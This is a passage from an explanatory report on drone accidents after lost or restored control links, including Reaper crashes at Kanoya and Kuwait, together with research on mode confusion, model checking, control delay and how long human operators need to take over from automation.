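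| Launch and recovery pilot, after taking over | He had orders to continue the mission. He did not know that the aircraft was too high for its approach. | Returning to the runway on the missed-approach route, with his override keeping it above the planned height |
| Instructor pilot, at the final approach fix | The instructor was also unaware of the height error, and did not know that only a new route would stop the landing. | Starting a landing about 4,000 feet too high, with no go-around left |

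Experimenters have measured how well operators keep track of a system's modes, but this crew had never learned that the aircraft could be in this state.

### What the board found

The board's president named two causes. The launch and recovery pilot selected commands incorrectly, which led to "controlled flight into terrain", the aviation term for flying a working aircraft into the ground, and the instructor did not give the pilot enough input to prevent it.

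He found two other significant contributing factors. First, the mission control pilot had not followed the established procedure, which delayed the descent and led the aircraft to select the missed-approach route. Second, the workstation lockup had left that pilot unable to control the aircraft. The president included in the second factor the lack of any documented procedure on making many detailed status requests in a short time.

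That last point reflects the board's suspicion that requests for status reports may have overloaded the system and locked up the workstation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the mission control pilot had requested several detailed status reports from the aircraft within one minute, and that the log recorded the lockup at the same time. The board did not treat this timing as proof. A pilot might also request several reports because something already seems wrong. Even if the requests caused the lockup, the pilot broke no written rule by making them.

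### Whether pilot error explains the crash

A news story on AviationPros attributed the crash to "pilot error" and said that three pilots, including the instructor, had made a series of errors in giving commands. This fairly reflects the two causes that the board's president named, but it omits the lack of a procedure for the lockup and the design of the approach logic.

The case for pilot error is strongest for the mission control pilot, who did not follow an established procedure in time. It is also fairly strong for the height error, because a pilot should compare the aircraft's altitude with what the approach requires, and can do so without knowing the missed-approach logic. But an override may make the comparison harder. A mock-up of the main flight display in Molinari's slides shows the actual altitude next to the commanded altitude, and the next waypoint's altitude in a separate block.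 When an aircraft is following an override, the actual and commanded altitudes match, which looks normal. The pilot has to check the waypoint altitude to see that the aircraft is too high. The displays in use in 2021 may have been different.

Pilot error is a weak explanation for the failure to command a new route. Neither the pilot nor the instructor, whose job was to catch the pilot's mistakes, knew the relevant rule, so the fault more likely lies in the training, the manuals or the display. The NTSB had blamed the Nogales crash, which also began with a locked console, partly on an instructor's absence, but at Grand Forks an instructor took part and this did not prevent the crash. The finding that the instructor gave too little input is also hard to reconcile with the finding that the instructor did not know what input was needed.

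Pilots may not learn this rule from ordinary flying. The 2026 manual allows crews to fly planned go-arounds for practice but allows simulated emergencies only in the simulator. If the same restriction applied in 2021, a pilot could have flown many go-arounds without taking over an aircraft that was on its last go-around.

It also seems likely that the aircraft would have landed safely if the second crew had sent no commands. The board attributed the extra 4,000 feet to the override, and without the override the aircraft should have flown its second approach at the planned heights. The automation had already handled a fault during an early test flight. FlightGlobal reported that one of the aircraft's mission computers malfunctioned, the other took control, and the aircraft flew a preprogrammed contingency plan back to Edwards Air Force Base in California and landed near the centreline of the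 runway.

Leaving the aircraft alone is not always safe, because a preprogrammed plan can be out of date. Cantwell gives the example of an aircraft that is set to hold for three hours but has fuel for only two. A pilot who regains the link in time should certainly intervene in that case. The second crew at Grand Forks had a working link and a working aircraft, and first needed to find out where the aircraft's current plan would take it.

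Under the 2026 manual, pilots may not change over until the aircraft can fly without their intervention throughout the briefing and handover, unless operational reasons require otherwise. During a malfunction, the outgoing crew must make sure the incoming crew fully understands the fault and the aircraft's status, and may have to stay and help. These rules date from nearly five years after the crash, so the crews in 2021 may have been under different ones.

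A briefing from the outgoing pilot would have helped, but only as far as that pilot understood the situation, and the pilot's workstation had locked up before the aircraft selected the missed-approach route. The aircraft itself was the most reliable source for the current plan. On reconnecting, the station could show the new crew the active route and the height required at the next fix, and warn them that no go-around remained and that an altitude override would not cancel the landing.

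## Reaper accidents when the radio link failed or returned

On 22 August 2023 a Reaper touched down normally at Kanoya Air Base in southern Japan, lost its radio uplink three seconds later, and took off again by itself at full power. When the uplink came back, the pilot regained control of the engine at once, but the throttle lever in the ground control station was still at idle. The aircraft stalled and hit the runway. Nobody was hurt, but the $21.5 million aircraft was beyond repair.

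At Kanoya, control of the Reaper returned to the pilot automatically, whereas the second crew at Grand Forks had to reconnect to their Global Hawk and send it commands before they could do any harm. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025) announced the findings almost two years after the Kanoya crash, and the U.S. Air Force board's report gives the sequence of events to the second.

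### From touchdown to impact

The crew, a pilot and a sensor operator who works the camera, specialised in take-offs and landings. They took over the aircraft from a distant mission crew at about 01:46 GMT, sixteen minutes before the landing. The pilot had planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft was too far above its glide slope, the planned path of descent, so he decided to land it by hand.

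| Time (GMT) | What happened | What set the engine power |
|---|---|---|
| 02:02:11 | The wheels touched the runway. The pilot moved the throttle to ground idle, as the procedure requires. | The pilot's lever, at idle |
| 02:02:14 | The uplink failed, and the aircraft's software began a go-around. | The software, at full power |
| 02:02:23 | The aircraft left the runway. | The software, at full power |
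| 02:02:29 | The uplink returned, and control passed back to the pilot automatically. | The pilot's lever, at idle |
| 02:02:33 | The aircraft reached its highest point, stalled and began to sink. | The pilot's lever, at idle |
| 02:02:40 | The pilot pushed the throttle fully forward and commanded a steep climb. | The pilot's lever, at full power |
| 02:02:44 | The aircraft hit the runway. | The pilot's lever, at full power |

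A wing stalls, losing lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The software had raised the nose to climb, but the engine was at idle and could not maintain the speed the climb needed. The pilot's last command deepened the stall by raising the nose much further than the go-around procedure recommends. The landing gear collapsed on impact, and the aircraft veered off the runway and struck a light box, which cut off part of the left wingtip.

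The software's response, which the Air Force calls high-speed lost-link logic, is meant to get a Reaper away from the ground, people and buildings if the link fails during take-off or landing. Once the uplink has been down for longer than a set "arming time", the flight computer begins the lost-link routine. If the aircraft is below a preset height, it climbs ahead, usually in line with the runway, and then starts its emergency mission, the route the pilot has programmed for flight without a link.

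If the uplink returns at any point, the computer cancels the whole routine. The aircraft then immediately obeys the pilot's controls again, but only if the pilot was flying by hand before the link failed. So if the automatic landing had gone ahead, the returning uplink would probably not have cut the power.

### A link that failed every day

The crew had link problems daily during their deployment. On 6 July technicians replaced a snapped fibre-optic cable between the ground control station and the ground data terminal, the unit that transmits to the aircraft. On 12 August they replaced an aircraft antenna and its cable after the signal weakened. On 21 August, the day before the crash, someone reported that the link dropped when the aircraft turned because this antenna was slow to swing towards the ground terminal. The equipment passed an operational check each time.

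After the crash, the manufacturer, General Atomics, tested eight parts of the aircraft's uplink system. Seven worked normally, but the eighth, the ten-day-old antenna cable, had a damaged connector and was close to complete failure. Because of this cable, the crew had been landing with an antenna setting poorly suited to landings. The ground terminal was also misaligned, and its fibre-optic connection was degraded. General Atomics judged that these faults together made the link unreliable, but it could not determine how the uplink had come back.

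The technicians at Kanoya kept repairing the link, whereas the operators at Nogales had come to accept frozen screens. But a ground check shows only that a link works at that moment and in that position, and the fault reported on 21 August appeared when the aircraft turned in flight.

### What the crew noticed and what they should have done

When the uplink failed, the crew in the ground control station heard a loud beep, a red warning showed that the line-of-sight uplink was lost, and the camera picture switched from daylight television to infrared. The board concluded from the station's recordings that the crew recognised that the aircraft was going around but were unaware that it had entered its lost-link logic.

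Crews who launch and land Reapers have two standard responses to a lost uplink. The pilot can match the controls to what the software is commanding, which in a go-around means full throttle and a moderate climb, while the sensor operator looks across to check the settings. Or the crew can switch off the ground data terminal, which prevents the uplink from returning and keeps the aircraft under its own control.

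Crews discuss this emergency in the briefing before every departure and arrival. The cockpit transcript shows that the Kanoya pilot knew he could disconnect the terminal, but he neither disconnected it nor moved the throttle during the 15 seconds the uplink was down.

### What the board blamed

The board's president named two causes. The first was the loss of the uplink just after touchdown, since the crew would otherwise have landed safely. The second was the crew's response. The pilot did not carry out the go-around procedure, and the sensor operator did not verify the throttle and pitch settings. The president also listed the poor state of the link, the overlooked warning and the pilot's excessive pitch command during the stall as contributing factors.

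The case against the crew is stronger at Kanoya than at Grand Forks, where neither the pilot nor the instructor knew the relevant rule. The Kanoya pilot was qualified to instruct, had about 1,500 hours on the Reaper and had flown 19 sorties in the previous 30 days. The procedure was standard, and the link had been failing every day. The board thought the crew should have been ready, which seems right.

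However, the board classed the crew's lapse as an "overlooked caution/warning", which fits the evidence badly. The US Department of Defense defines that category as setting aside a warning one has correctly perceived and understood, in order to deal with something that seems more urgent. A crew who did not know that the lost-link logic was running had not fully understood the warning. The warning concerned only the radio, so they had to work out for themselves that the software was now flying the aircraft and that their idle throttle would take effect again as soon as the radio recovered.

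The board does not list the rule that gave control back to an idle throttle as a cause or contributing factor. It uses the rule to explain the stall, but treats it as a fixed feature of the aircraft that crews have to work around. The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the Nogales accident had also left out the double-function lever.

The reset rule has some merit, because many link failures last only a moment and a pilot who is landing by hand needs the brakes and steering back as soon as possible. If the uplink had returned while the Reaper was still rolling slowly, an idle throttle would have been right, and the pilot could have finished the landing. The idle setting became dangerous only as the aircraft gathered speed and left the ground. As the board describes it, the rule is the same whether the link returns on the runway or in the air.

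The ICAO standards for civil aircraft would have required the pilot to take a deliberate action before the aircraft returned to normal control. At Kanoya, the Reaper would then have kept climbing until the pilot was ready. A block on mismatched settings, like the one proposed after Nogales, would also have kept the idle command from reaching the engine. Either measure could delay the pilot by crucial seconds if the link came back during a landing roll, so a designer might apply it only while the aircraft is airborne. The Air Force's remedy does not change the software and depends on two people acting correctly within seconds.

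### The switching rule and the crew's picture of it

The part of the rule that mattered at Kanoya has two states, and the aircraft switches between them only when the link is lost or restored. The first diagram below shows how the aircraft behaves after a manual landing. The second shows what the crew probably believed, inferred from the board's finding that they saw a go-around but did not know the lost-link logic was flying it.

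```
THE AIRCRAFT

                    uplink down past arming time
  MANUAL           ------------------------------>  LOST-LINK GO-AROUND
  lever sets                                        software sets
  the power        <------------------------------  full power
                    uplink returns

THE CREW'S LIKELY PICTURE

                    aircraft climbs away
  LANDING          ------------------------------>  GOING AROUND
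  idle power                                        full power

                    (no arrow back)
```

The two diagrams match until 02:02:29, except that the crew's leaves out the reason for the climb. When the uplink then returns, the aircraft goes back to manual control, but the crew's diagram stays at "going around" because it doesn't include the link's return. From that moment, the crew expects full power while the engine is at idle.

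A table can show the same rule by listing the engine power for each combination of link status and lever position during a go-around.

| | Lever at idle | Lever at full power |
|---|---|---|
| **Uplink down** | Full power | Full power |
| **Uplink working** | Idle power | Full power |

Only one of the four combinations is dangerous, and each version of the standard procedure prevents it. One version is to push the lever forward, so that the link can drop and return without affecting the engine (right-hand column). The other is to switch off the terminal, so that the lever has no effect (top row).

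The top row also shows why doing nothing could seem safe. The Reaper climbed normally for the first six seconds after lift-off with the lever at idle, so the pilot could not tell from the climb that the lever was in the wrong place. As at Nogales, the power could drop without the pilot touching anything.

### Searching for mismatches by computer

A person can find the dangerous combination on paper when there are only two states and one lever, but a real control system may have thousands of combinations, and the dangerous ones may appear only after an unlikely series of events. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed having a computer search for them. The analyst lists the system's states and the events that move it between them, then does the same for the operator's mental model, the simplified idea of the system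 that a person uses to predict what it will do. A program runs the two side by side through every possible order of events and reports any sequence after which they disagree. Engineers call this exhaustive search model checking, and they had already used it on computer hardware and communication protocols.

Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. A captain cleared to climb to 5,000 feet set that altitude on the autopilot, which armed a "capture" function to stop the climb there. A little above 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture function, because the new mode would now stop the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and nothing was left to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it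 didn't arm," he said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that the capture function had gone was the disappearance of a short label from a display.

The model needs just three variables. One is the autopilot's mode *p*, which can be climbing at a set rate, climbing at a set airspeed, levelling off or holding altitude. The second, *c*, is true if the capture function is armed. The third, *m*, is true if the pilot believes that the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. In reality it will stop if the function is armed or if the aircraft is already levelling off, so the pilot's belief is correct as long as

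*m* = (*c* or *p* = levelling off).

Murφ, a program developed at Stanford University, took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer to find a sequence that breaks this condition, the same one that had caught out the captain. The pilot arms the capture function, so *m* and *c* are both true. As the aircraft nears the altitude, *c* becomes false and *p* changes to levelling off, so the condition still holds. The pilot then selects a rate of climb, and the condition fails because *m* is still true while *c* is false and *p* is no longer levelling off.

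The search became more useful once Rushby began to repair the design. Leveson and Palmer had found the same mismatch by examining a specification by hand, and had suggested keeping the capture function armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Using Murφ, Rushby found that this repair created a second mismatch. If the pilot paused the climb by selecting altitude hold, the autopilot would disarm the function while the pilot still relied on it. When Rushby changed that, the program found a third mismatch, in which the pilot could press the button to cancel the capture during the levelling-off and the aircraft would level off anyway. After one more change, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no mismatch. Rushby claimed only that each proposed change took minutes to test, not that his model matched the real autopilot.

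The Kanoya diagrams have the same structure as those in the autopilot example. The pilot's mental model in that example leaves out the moment when the aircraft nears its altitude, and the Kanoya crew's left out the return of the uplink. The program would check whether the engine is at full power whenever the crew believes that the aircraft is going around. It would find a short sequence that violates this condition: the uplink fails, the aircraft goes around, and the uplink returns with the lever still at idle.

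### Displays and forgetful operators

A correct mental model does not help a person who has lost track of the current state. Rushby added a "whoops" rule that could flip the pilot's belief about the capture function at any moment, and the program then found many errors. He next gave the pilot a light that was on whenever the function was armed, and a habit of checking it before each action. With both, none of the pilot's own actions could produce a surprise, even if the pilot had forgotten the state beforehand.

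To get this result, he relaxed the test so that the program compared the pilot's belief with reality only after the pilot had done something. He reasoned that a wrong belief does no harm until the pilot acts on it. That is reasonable for his autopilot, but an analyst who applied the relaxed test to the Reaper would miss the Kanoya accident. The pilot moved the throttle to idle at touchdown, when he knew what it would do, and left it there until he pushed it forward eleven seconds after the uplink had returned. The power dropped between those two actions. To catch a handover that happens by itself, the program has to compare belief with reality after every event, including changes in the link.

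Some displays omit information that an operator needs to predict what an action will do. Rushby noted that Degani and Heymann had described an autopilot then in use with this defect. The problem differs slightly from a wrong belief, because even an operator with perfect memory and full attention cannot choose correctly if two states look the same on the screen but respond differently to the same input. The Reaper's display did distinguish a lost uplink from a working one, so this defect does not explain Kanoya.

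In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) later applied model checking to the systems that drivers use. They looked for two kinds of ambiguity: specifications that would let two manufacturers build systems that behave differently, and interfaces that do not make the system's internal state clear to the driver. They found 23 transitions of the first kind, which they traced to three ambiguities in the system, and 52 that broke at least one of their interface rules.

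### What the method cannot detect

A model checker can prove that a trap exists in the models it is given, but it cannot show how often people will fall into it. If it finds no faults, that result applies only to the mental model and level of detail the analyst chose. Rushby said the aim was to find faults, not to prove that there are none. He thought incomplete models were still worth checking, because in other fields a complete search of a simplified system had generally found more problems than partial tests of the real one. A simulator session with test pilots is more realistic but can cover only a few of the possible sequences.

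The analyst also needs a source for the operator's mental model, which can't be observed directly. Rushby suggested training material or specialists in human factors. A model based on the Kanoya training would have missed the accident, because crews were trained to match the throttle or switch off the terminal, and a crew that always does this never encounters the dangerous combination. To find the accident, the analyst would also have to include a crew that skips this step, which Rushby's method allows but does not require.

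The method, he wrote, does not cover an operator's difficulty in recalling the right mental model or excessive demands on attention. One or both may explain the accident at Kanoya. The pilot knew he could disconnect the terminal, so he may have had the correct model but failed to recall it when the landing suddenly turned into a take-off. Or he may never have connected the warning with the climb. The recordings fit either account. The remedy depends on which is right, because a clearer explanation of the logic would help a crew who misunderstood it but do little for one who understood it and was overloaded.

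Rushby's models also do not represent time, so they make no distinction between an uplink that returns after 15 seconds and one that returns after 15 minutes, although a crew would have plenty of time to move a lever in the second case. They leave out the physics that turned an idle engine into a stall within four seconds. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined the search with a simulation that includes time. For a case like Kanoya, such a simulation would need realistic figures for how long people take to resume control, which experimenters have measured.

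### The same low throttle without a link failure

On 11 February 2024 another Reaper crashed because its throttle was set too low when control passed to the pilot, though the link had not been lost. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9A Reaper 13-4231, Sunday 11 February 2024*, the pilot started an automatic take-off but did not then move the throttle to 100 per cent, as the checklist required. The take-off went ahead because the automatic system was setting the power. When he switched the system off, the thrust fell to idle. The aircraft climbed for a while as it lost speed, then sank and hit the ground 23 seconds after the switch-off. The pilot pushed the throttle fully forward one second before impact, too late for the engine to respond.

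The investigators recreated the flight in a simulator. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* reports that the pilot could probably have saved the aircraft by correcting the throttle within 18 seconds of taking manual control. The board thought this was long enough, and that he should have worked out what was wrong before making an emergency radio call. At Kanoya, the impact came only 15 seconds after the uplink returned.

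This pilot chose when to take back control and still did not match the lever first. That weakens the idea that a deliberate action by the pilot is enough to make a handover back safe. The system would also have to block the handover of engine control while the lever was at idle and the aircraft was climbing. The crash happened less than six months after the Kanoya accident and well before the Air Force published its findings on Kanoya.

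### Switching off the transmitter with an old plan on board

The second version of the standard procedure is to turn off the ground terminal, which leaves the aircraft to follow its emergency mission. That mission was out of date when a Reaper crashed in May 2017. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Occurrence # 210605*, a landing crew took over the aircraft at about 20:03 GMT, updated the starting point of its emergency mission and tried to send it the new version. The pilot also chose to switch off an onboard modem before landing, which cut the aircraft's separate link to the mission crew.

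At about 20:25, on the final approach, a high-power transmission from another Reaper on the ground blocked the landing crew's downlink, so they could no longer tell what their aircraft was doing. The uplink still worked, so about a minute later the crew cut it, as their emergency procedure required, and the aircraft began its emergency mission. Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018) reports that the updated instructions had never got through. The Reaper flew away from the airfield and crashed.

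Cutting the uplink would have protected the crew at Kanoya from an outdated throttle setting. The crew in 2017 did cut it, and so risked having the aircraft fly an outdated emergency mission. Which risk is greater depends on whether the aircraft has confirmed that it received the latest emergency mission. Without that confirmation, a crew who cut the link cannot be sure where the aircraft will go.

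### Kuwait, 2020

Air Combat Command reports that on 24 September 2020, a Reaper was rolling along the runway after landing at Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait when a crew from another unit tried to launch a different Reaper on the same line-of-sight frequency. The landing aircraft lost its uplink and began an uncontrolled left turn. Its lost-link procedure then attempted to bring the engine to full power and go around. The aircraft ran off the prepared surface and suffered catastrophic damage.

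At Kanoya, the same kind of procedure had lifted the Reaper off the runway safely, and the trouble began when the uplink returned. In Kuwait, the aircraft was already turning when the software commanded power. Climbing straight ahead is a sensible response to a lost link if the aircraft is pointing along the runway and moving fast enough. If it is swinging off the runway, more power makes the excursion worse, so closing the throttle would probably have been safer in Kuwait.

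In Kuwait and in the 2017 crash on approach, a signal from another American Reaper on the same airfield unintentionally interfered with the link. In Kuwait, the other unit could have ended the interference by stopping its transmission if someone had told it.

### Two Predators that never came back

A lost-link procedure works only if the aircraft can still carry it out. On 21 August 2017 a Predator was flying normally at 13,000 feet when its crew lost the link. The aircraft should have begun its emergency mission, but the U.S. Air Force board found no evidence that it did. The crew and maintenance staff were still responding to the lost link when radar controllers told them the aircraft had crashed.

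According to the board's report on the 2017 crash, General Atomics concluded that the primary control module, a critical part of the flight controls, had most likely failed, and that this had also broken the satellite link. Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019), which places the crash in south-east Turkey, instead gives the loss of the link as the cause. Technicians had installed the module six days earlier, after routine checks found a fault. A single failure thus took away both the operator's control and the automatic flight that was supposed to replace it, much as the closed fuel valve at Nogales had disabled several backups at once.

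On 4 September 2017 a second Predator disappeared about 16 hours into a mission. Within a minute of taking the controls, a new crew lost both video and command. According to the U.S. Air Force board, the crew ran the emergency checklist without success. They asked radar controllers and the pilot of a nearby fighter to look for the aircraft around its last known position and along the route of its emergency mission, but neither could identify it with certainty.

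The board found nothing wrong with the crew's training or the cockpit equipment, and the station's data logs showed no malfunction, although the timing might suggest a mistake during the change of crew. Searchers had not found the wreckage when the board finished its work about a year later, so nobody could test the aircraft's own components. The board could conclude only that, for unknown reasons, the link had failed and the crew had been unable to restore it.

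In each case, the crew in the ground control station at first saw the same empty screen they would have seen if the Predator had lost its link and was flying its emergency mission as planned. In August the crew learned from radar that it was not, and in September they could not tell even from radar whether the aircraft was still in the air.

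## Experiments on mode confusion, delay and taking over control

A model checker can find designs that would mislead an operator with a particular belief about the system, but only experiments can measure how often trained people make mistakes and how long they take to recover. Researchers have studied mode confusion in airline pilots in simulators since the early 1990s. Others have measured how people steer robots over delayed links and how quickly drivers take back control from automated cars. An operator whose link has just come back may face all three problems at once, but most experiments study them separately.

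### How often pilots misread the automation

Mode awareness means knowing what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, treated a lack of mode awareness as a breakdown in coordination between people and machines, not simply as a failing of the pilot. In an earlier experiment, they tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown aircraft with this kind of automation for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training on it. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the experimenters set tasks, introduced faults and asked what the automation would do next.

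Fewer than six of the pilots had trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but unusual situations were much harder. Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle keeps driving the throttle levers towards take-off power, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect it to stop them moving forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step, and only three of those realised their mistake when asked about it directly.

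Later in the flight, the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Two indications vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The experimenters did not time the delays precisely.

Sarter and Woods chose tasks that earlier surveys and observations had shown to be troublesome, and for the abandoned take-off the pilots only described what they would do. The results therefore do not mean that pilots misread the automation 80 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that experienced pilots can manage a system well every day and still have large gaps in their understanding of it, which they may discover only in an emergency.

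*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested what pilots do when the autopilot is in the wrong mode. In an Airbus A320, a pilot can set the autopilot to descend at a chosen angle or a chosen vertical speed, using the same knob for both and a push-button to switch between them. On the original control panel, "-32" could mean an angle of 3.2 degrees or a descent of 3,200 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a 3.2-degree descent is only about 800 feet per minute, so an aircraft in vertical-speed mode by mistake would descend four times as fast as intended. Some people suspected that this confusion contributed to the crash of an A320 near Strasbourg in 1992.

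Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They believed the study was about landing in poor visibility with a head-up display. On each approach they asked for a descent angle, and an experimenter acting as the second pilot entered it. On the fourth approach, the experimenter secretly selected vertical speed instead.

| What the pilot did | Pilots |
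|---|---|
| Noticed at once and asked for the correct mode | 1 |
| Took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet | 1 |
| Took manual control after losing about 2,800 feet, too low to avoid the ground | 6 |
| Took no action before hitting the ground | 4 |

All twelve pilots noticed that something was wrong, but only one identified the mode. The rising speed and rate of descent worried the pilots, and some asked for speed brakes or a shallower angle, not realising that the aircraft was no longer following an angle. They had between 2,200 and 18,500 flight hours. Neither experience nor age made a significant difference, although a sample of twelve could be too small to detect a moderate one.

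The test was demanding because none of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, and the display did not show the autopilot's mode. Someone else had made the wrong selection, so the experiment is more like a lost link than an ordinary slip by a pilot, since a lost link also changes the mode without any action by the operator. The pilots could see how the aircraft was behaving but could not work out why.

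Sarter and Woods later ran a full simulation of flights in the A320, which was then among the most advanced airliners. Pilots still made mode errors, and the automation still surprised them. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to step in late or not at all, which Sarter and Woods thought might be because the A320's systems acted more independently and were more closely connected.

Comparable measurements for uncrewed aircraft are scarce. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding automation surprise*, interviewed nine pilots of medium and large uncrewed aircraft, five of them from the Royal Air Force. Each pilot described one time they had stepped in during automated flight and one time the system had prompted them to do so. The pilots talked about what the displays showed more often than any other topic. When describing the times the system had prompted them, they spoke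 more about trying to diagnose the fault before choosing what to do.

Only one of the 18 events was a communications link failure, while four were failures of the sensors that measure the air around the aircraft. The interviewers asked only for events that had not ended badly. The results therefore suggest where pilots have difficulty but give no error rate to compare with those from airliners.

### What delay does to the person steering

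In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at MIT, studied people working a remote mechanical hand over a delayed link. The operators made a small movement, waited to see the result, and moved again. This strategy avoids the overcorrection that delay otherwise causes, but it takes time. If a task needs 20 movements and the operator waits 1.5 seconds after each, the waiting adds 30 seconds.

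A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so its pilot can use this strategy only if an autopilot steers between commands. An operator who has to keep moving can also slow down, as people did in a recent experiment.

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers delayed the commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, people drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. Once consistent differences between participants were set aside, delay accounted for 67 per cent of the remaining variation in speed and 81 per cent of that in path error.

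Both measures first worsened significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Participants' brain activity had already changed between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a way that other studies associate with greater mental effort. If that interpretation is right, an operator can be working harder to cope with a poor link before a supervisor could see any problem in the vehicle's path.

The thresholds are less certain than the general trend. The participants were 23 years old on average. The paper also does not report varying the order of the delays, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Shively and colleagues had collected evidence that a delay of 50 milliseconds can harm manual control, well below the point at which these participants' driving got worse. A robot that can slow down at will is probably easier to control with a delay than an aircraft.

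Chen and colleagues suggested 400 milliseconds as the longest acceptable delay because speed and brain activity did not change significantly between 400 and 500 milliseconds. This seems too long, since performance had already worsened by 300 milliseconds. With ten participants, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that people had reached a limit.

Satellite links can have longer delays than any in this experiment. *Latency-Constrained UAV Operations over SATCOM* (Barua, 2026) gives typical round-trip times of 540 to 750 milliseconds through a geostationary satellite and 25 to 140 milliseconds through satellites in low orbit. Low-orbit satellites move quickly across the sky, so the link has to switch from one to the next, and the delay jumps unpredictably at each switch.

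The evidence does not clearly show that a varying delay is harder for operators than a constant one, though there is good reason to expect it. An operator can learn to wait a fixed half-second before judging the result of a command, but if the delay keeps changing, they cannot tell whether the command has failed, is late or needs repeating. However, in a test of remote control for very large machines, reported in *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency (2025)*, a constant delay of 150 milliseconds caused larger errors and longer completion times than a delay that varied between 0 and 150 milliseconds.

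That comparison was uneven. The varying delay averaged about 75 milliseconds, half the constant delay, and this lower average could easily explain the better results. A fair test would compare varying and constant delays that both average 75 milliseconds. It would also include longer delays, since an operator may hardly notice a variation of a few dozen milliseconds but could well struggle if the delay varied between one and four seconds.

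### How long people need to take over

Operators who have been watching the automation, or doing something else, must work out what is happening before they can react, unlike operators who are already steering. Most measurements of this come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle and then prompt the driver to take over.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 publications. They defined takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent. They cited an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79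 seconds.

Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a minority take much longer, so a system that allows only the average time will fail many of the people it is supposed to protect. Response times also depend on the surroundings. In one of the reviewed experiments, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

Drivers can begin using the controls before they understand the situation. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which the time people needed to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed between scenarios, probably because this movement is partly a reflex. In a study by Gold and colleagues, drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds with a five-second warning and 2.89 seconds with a seven-second warning, but they drove better with the longer warning.

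The time between the driver's first response and adequate control is harder to measure. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times in various studies from the warning times those studies recommended, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. The average takeover took 2.65 seconds, which left another 6.00 seconds. On these figures, more than two-thirds of a sufficient warning period comes after the driver has started to steer or brake.

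This is only an indirect estimate. Each study tried only a few warning times and judged them by its own standard, such as collisions, smooth driving or comfort. The six seconds therefore include some safety margin and do not show exactly when a driver's steering became steady. Still, a designer who treats the first movement of a lever as a completed handover will probably assume several seconds too early that the person is in control. At Kanoya, 11 seconds passed between the return of the link and the pilot's correction of the throttle, longer than most of the warnings recommended for drivers.

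### How far the vehicle travels in the meantime

Barua combines the two kinds of delay in a simple formula. If a vehicle moves at speed *v*, the round trip over the link takes *L*, and the person takes *T* to respond, the vehicle travels

*d* = *v* × (*L* + *T*).

Suppose that a drone flies at 30 metres a second, about 108 kilometres an hour. The link has a round trip of 1.5 seconds, and the operator takes 5 seconds to take over after a request appears on the screen. Then

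*d* = 30 × (1.5 + 5) = 195 metres.

The drone travels 150 metres while the operator takes over, and another 45 metres before the operator sees the correction begin, because the command has to reach the drone and the image has to come back. If the takeover request warned of an obstacle 150 metres ahead, the drone would reach it just as the operator sent the first command.

The request also takes time to reach the screen. If the delay is the same in each direction, the drone travels 22.5 metres in that time. In that case, it travels 195 metres between sending the request and starting the correction, and 217.5 metres before the operator sees the correction.

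Barua assumes a human response time of 250 milliseconds, which is reasonable for a trained pilot who is already steering and waiting for a signal but far too short for someone who has been watching the automation. The next table uses the same speed and link and changes only the person's response time.

| Human response | Time | Distance at 30 m/s with a 1.5-second round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot already steering, as Barua assumes | 0.25 s | 53 m |
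| Average takeover in cars on real roads | 1.14 s | 79 m |
| Average takeover across driving studies | 2.72 s | 127 m |
| Worked example | 5 s | 195 m |
| Slowest average in any of those studies | 19.79 s | 639 m |

In the worked example, a much faster link would help less than a more alert operator. Cutting the round-trip delay from 1.5 seconds to 0.1 saves 42 metres, while cutting the takeover time from 5 seconds to 3 saves 60. But the link delay recurs with every later command. If the first correction is wrong, the drone travels another 45 metres before the operator can see the result of the second, even if the operator reacts instantly.

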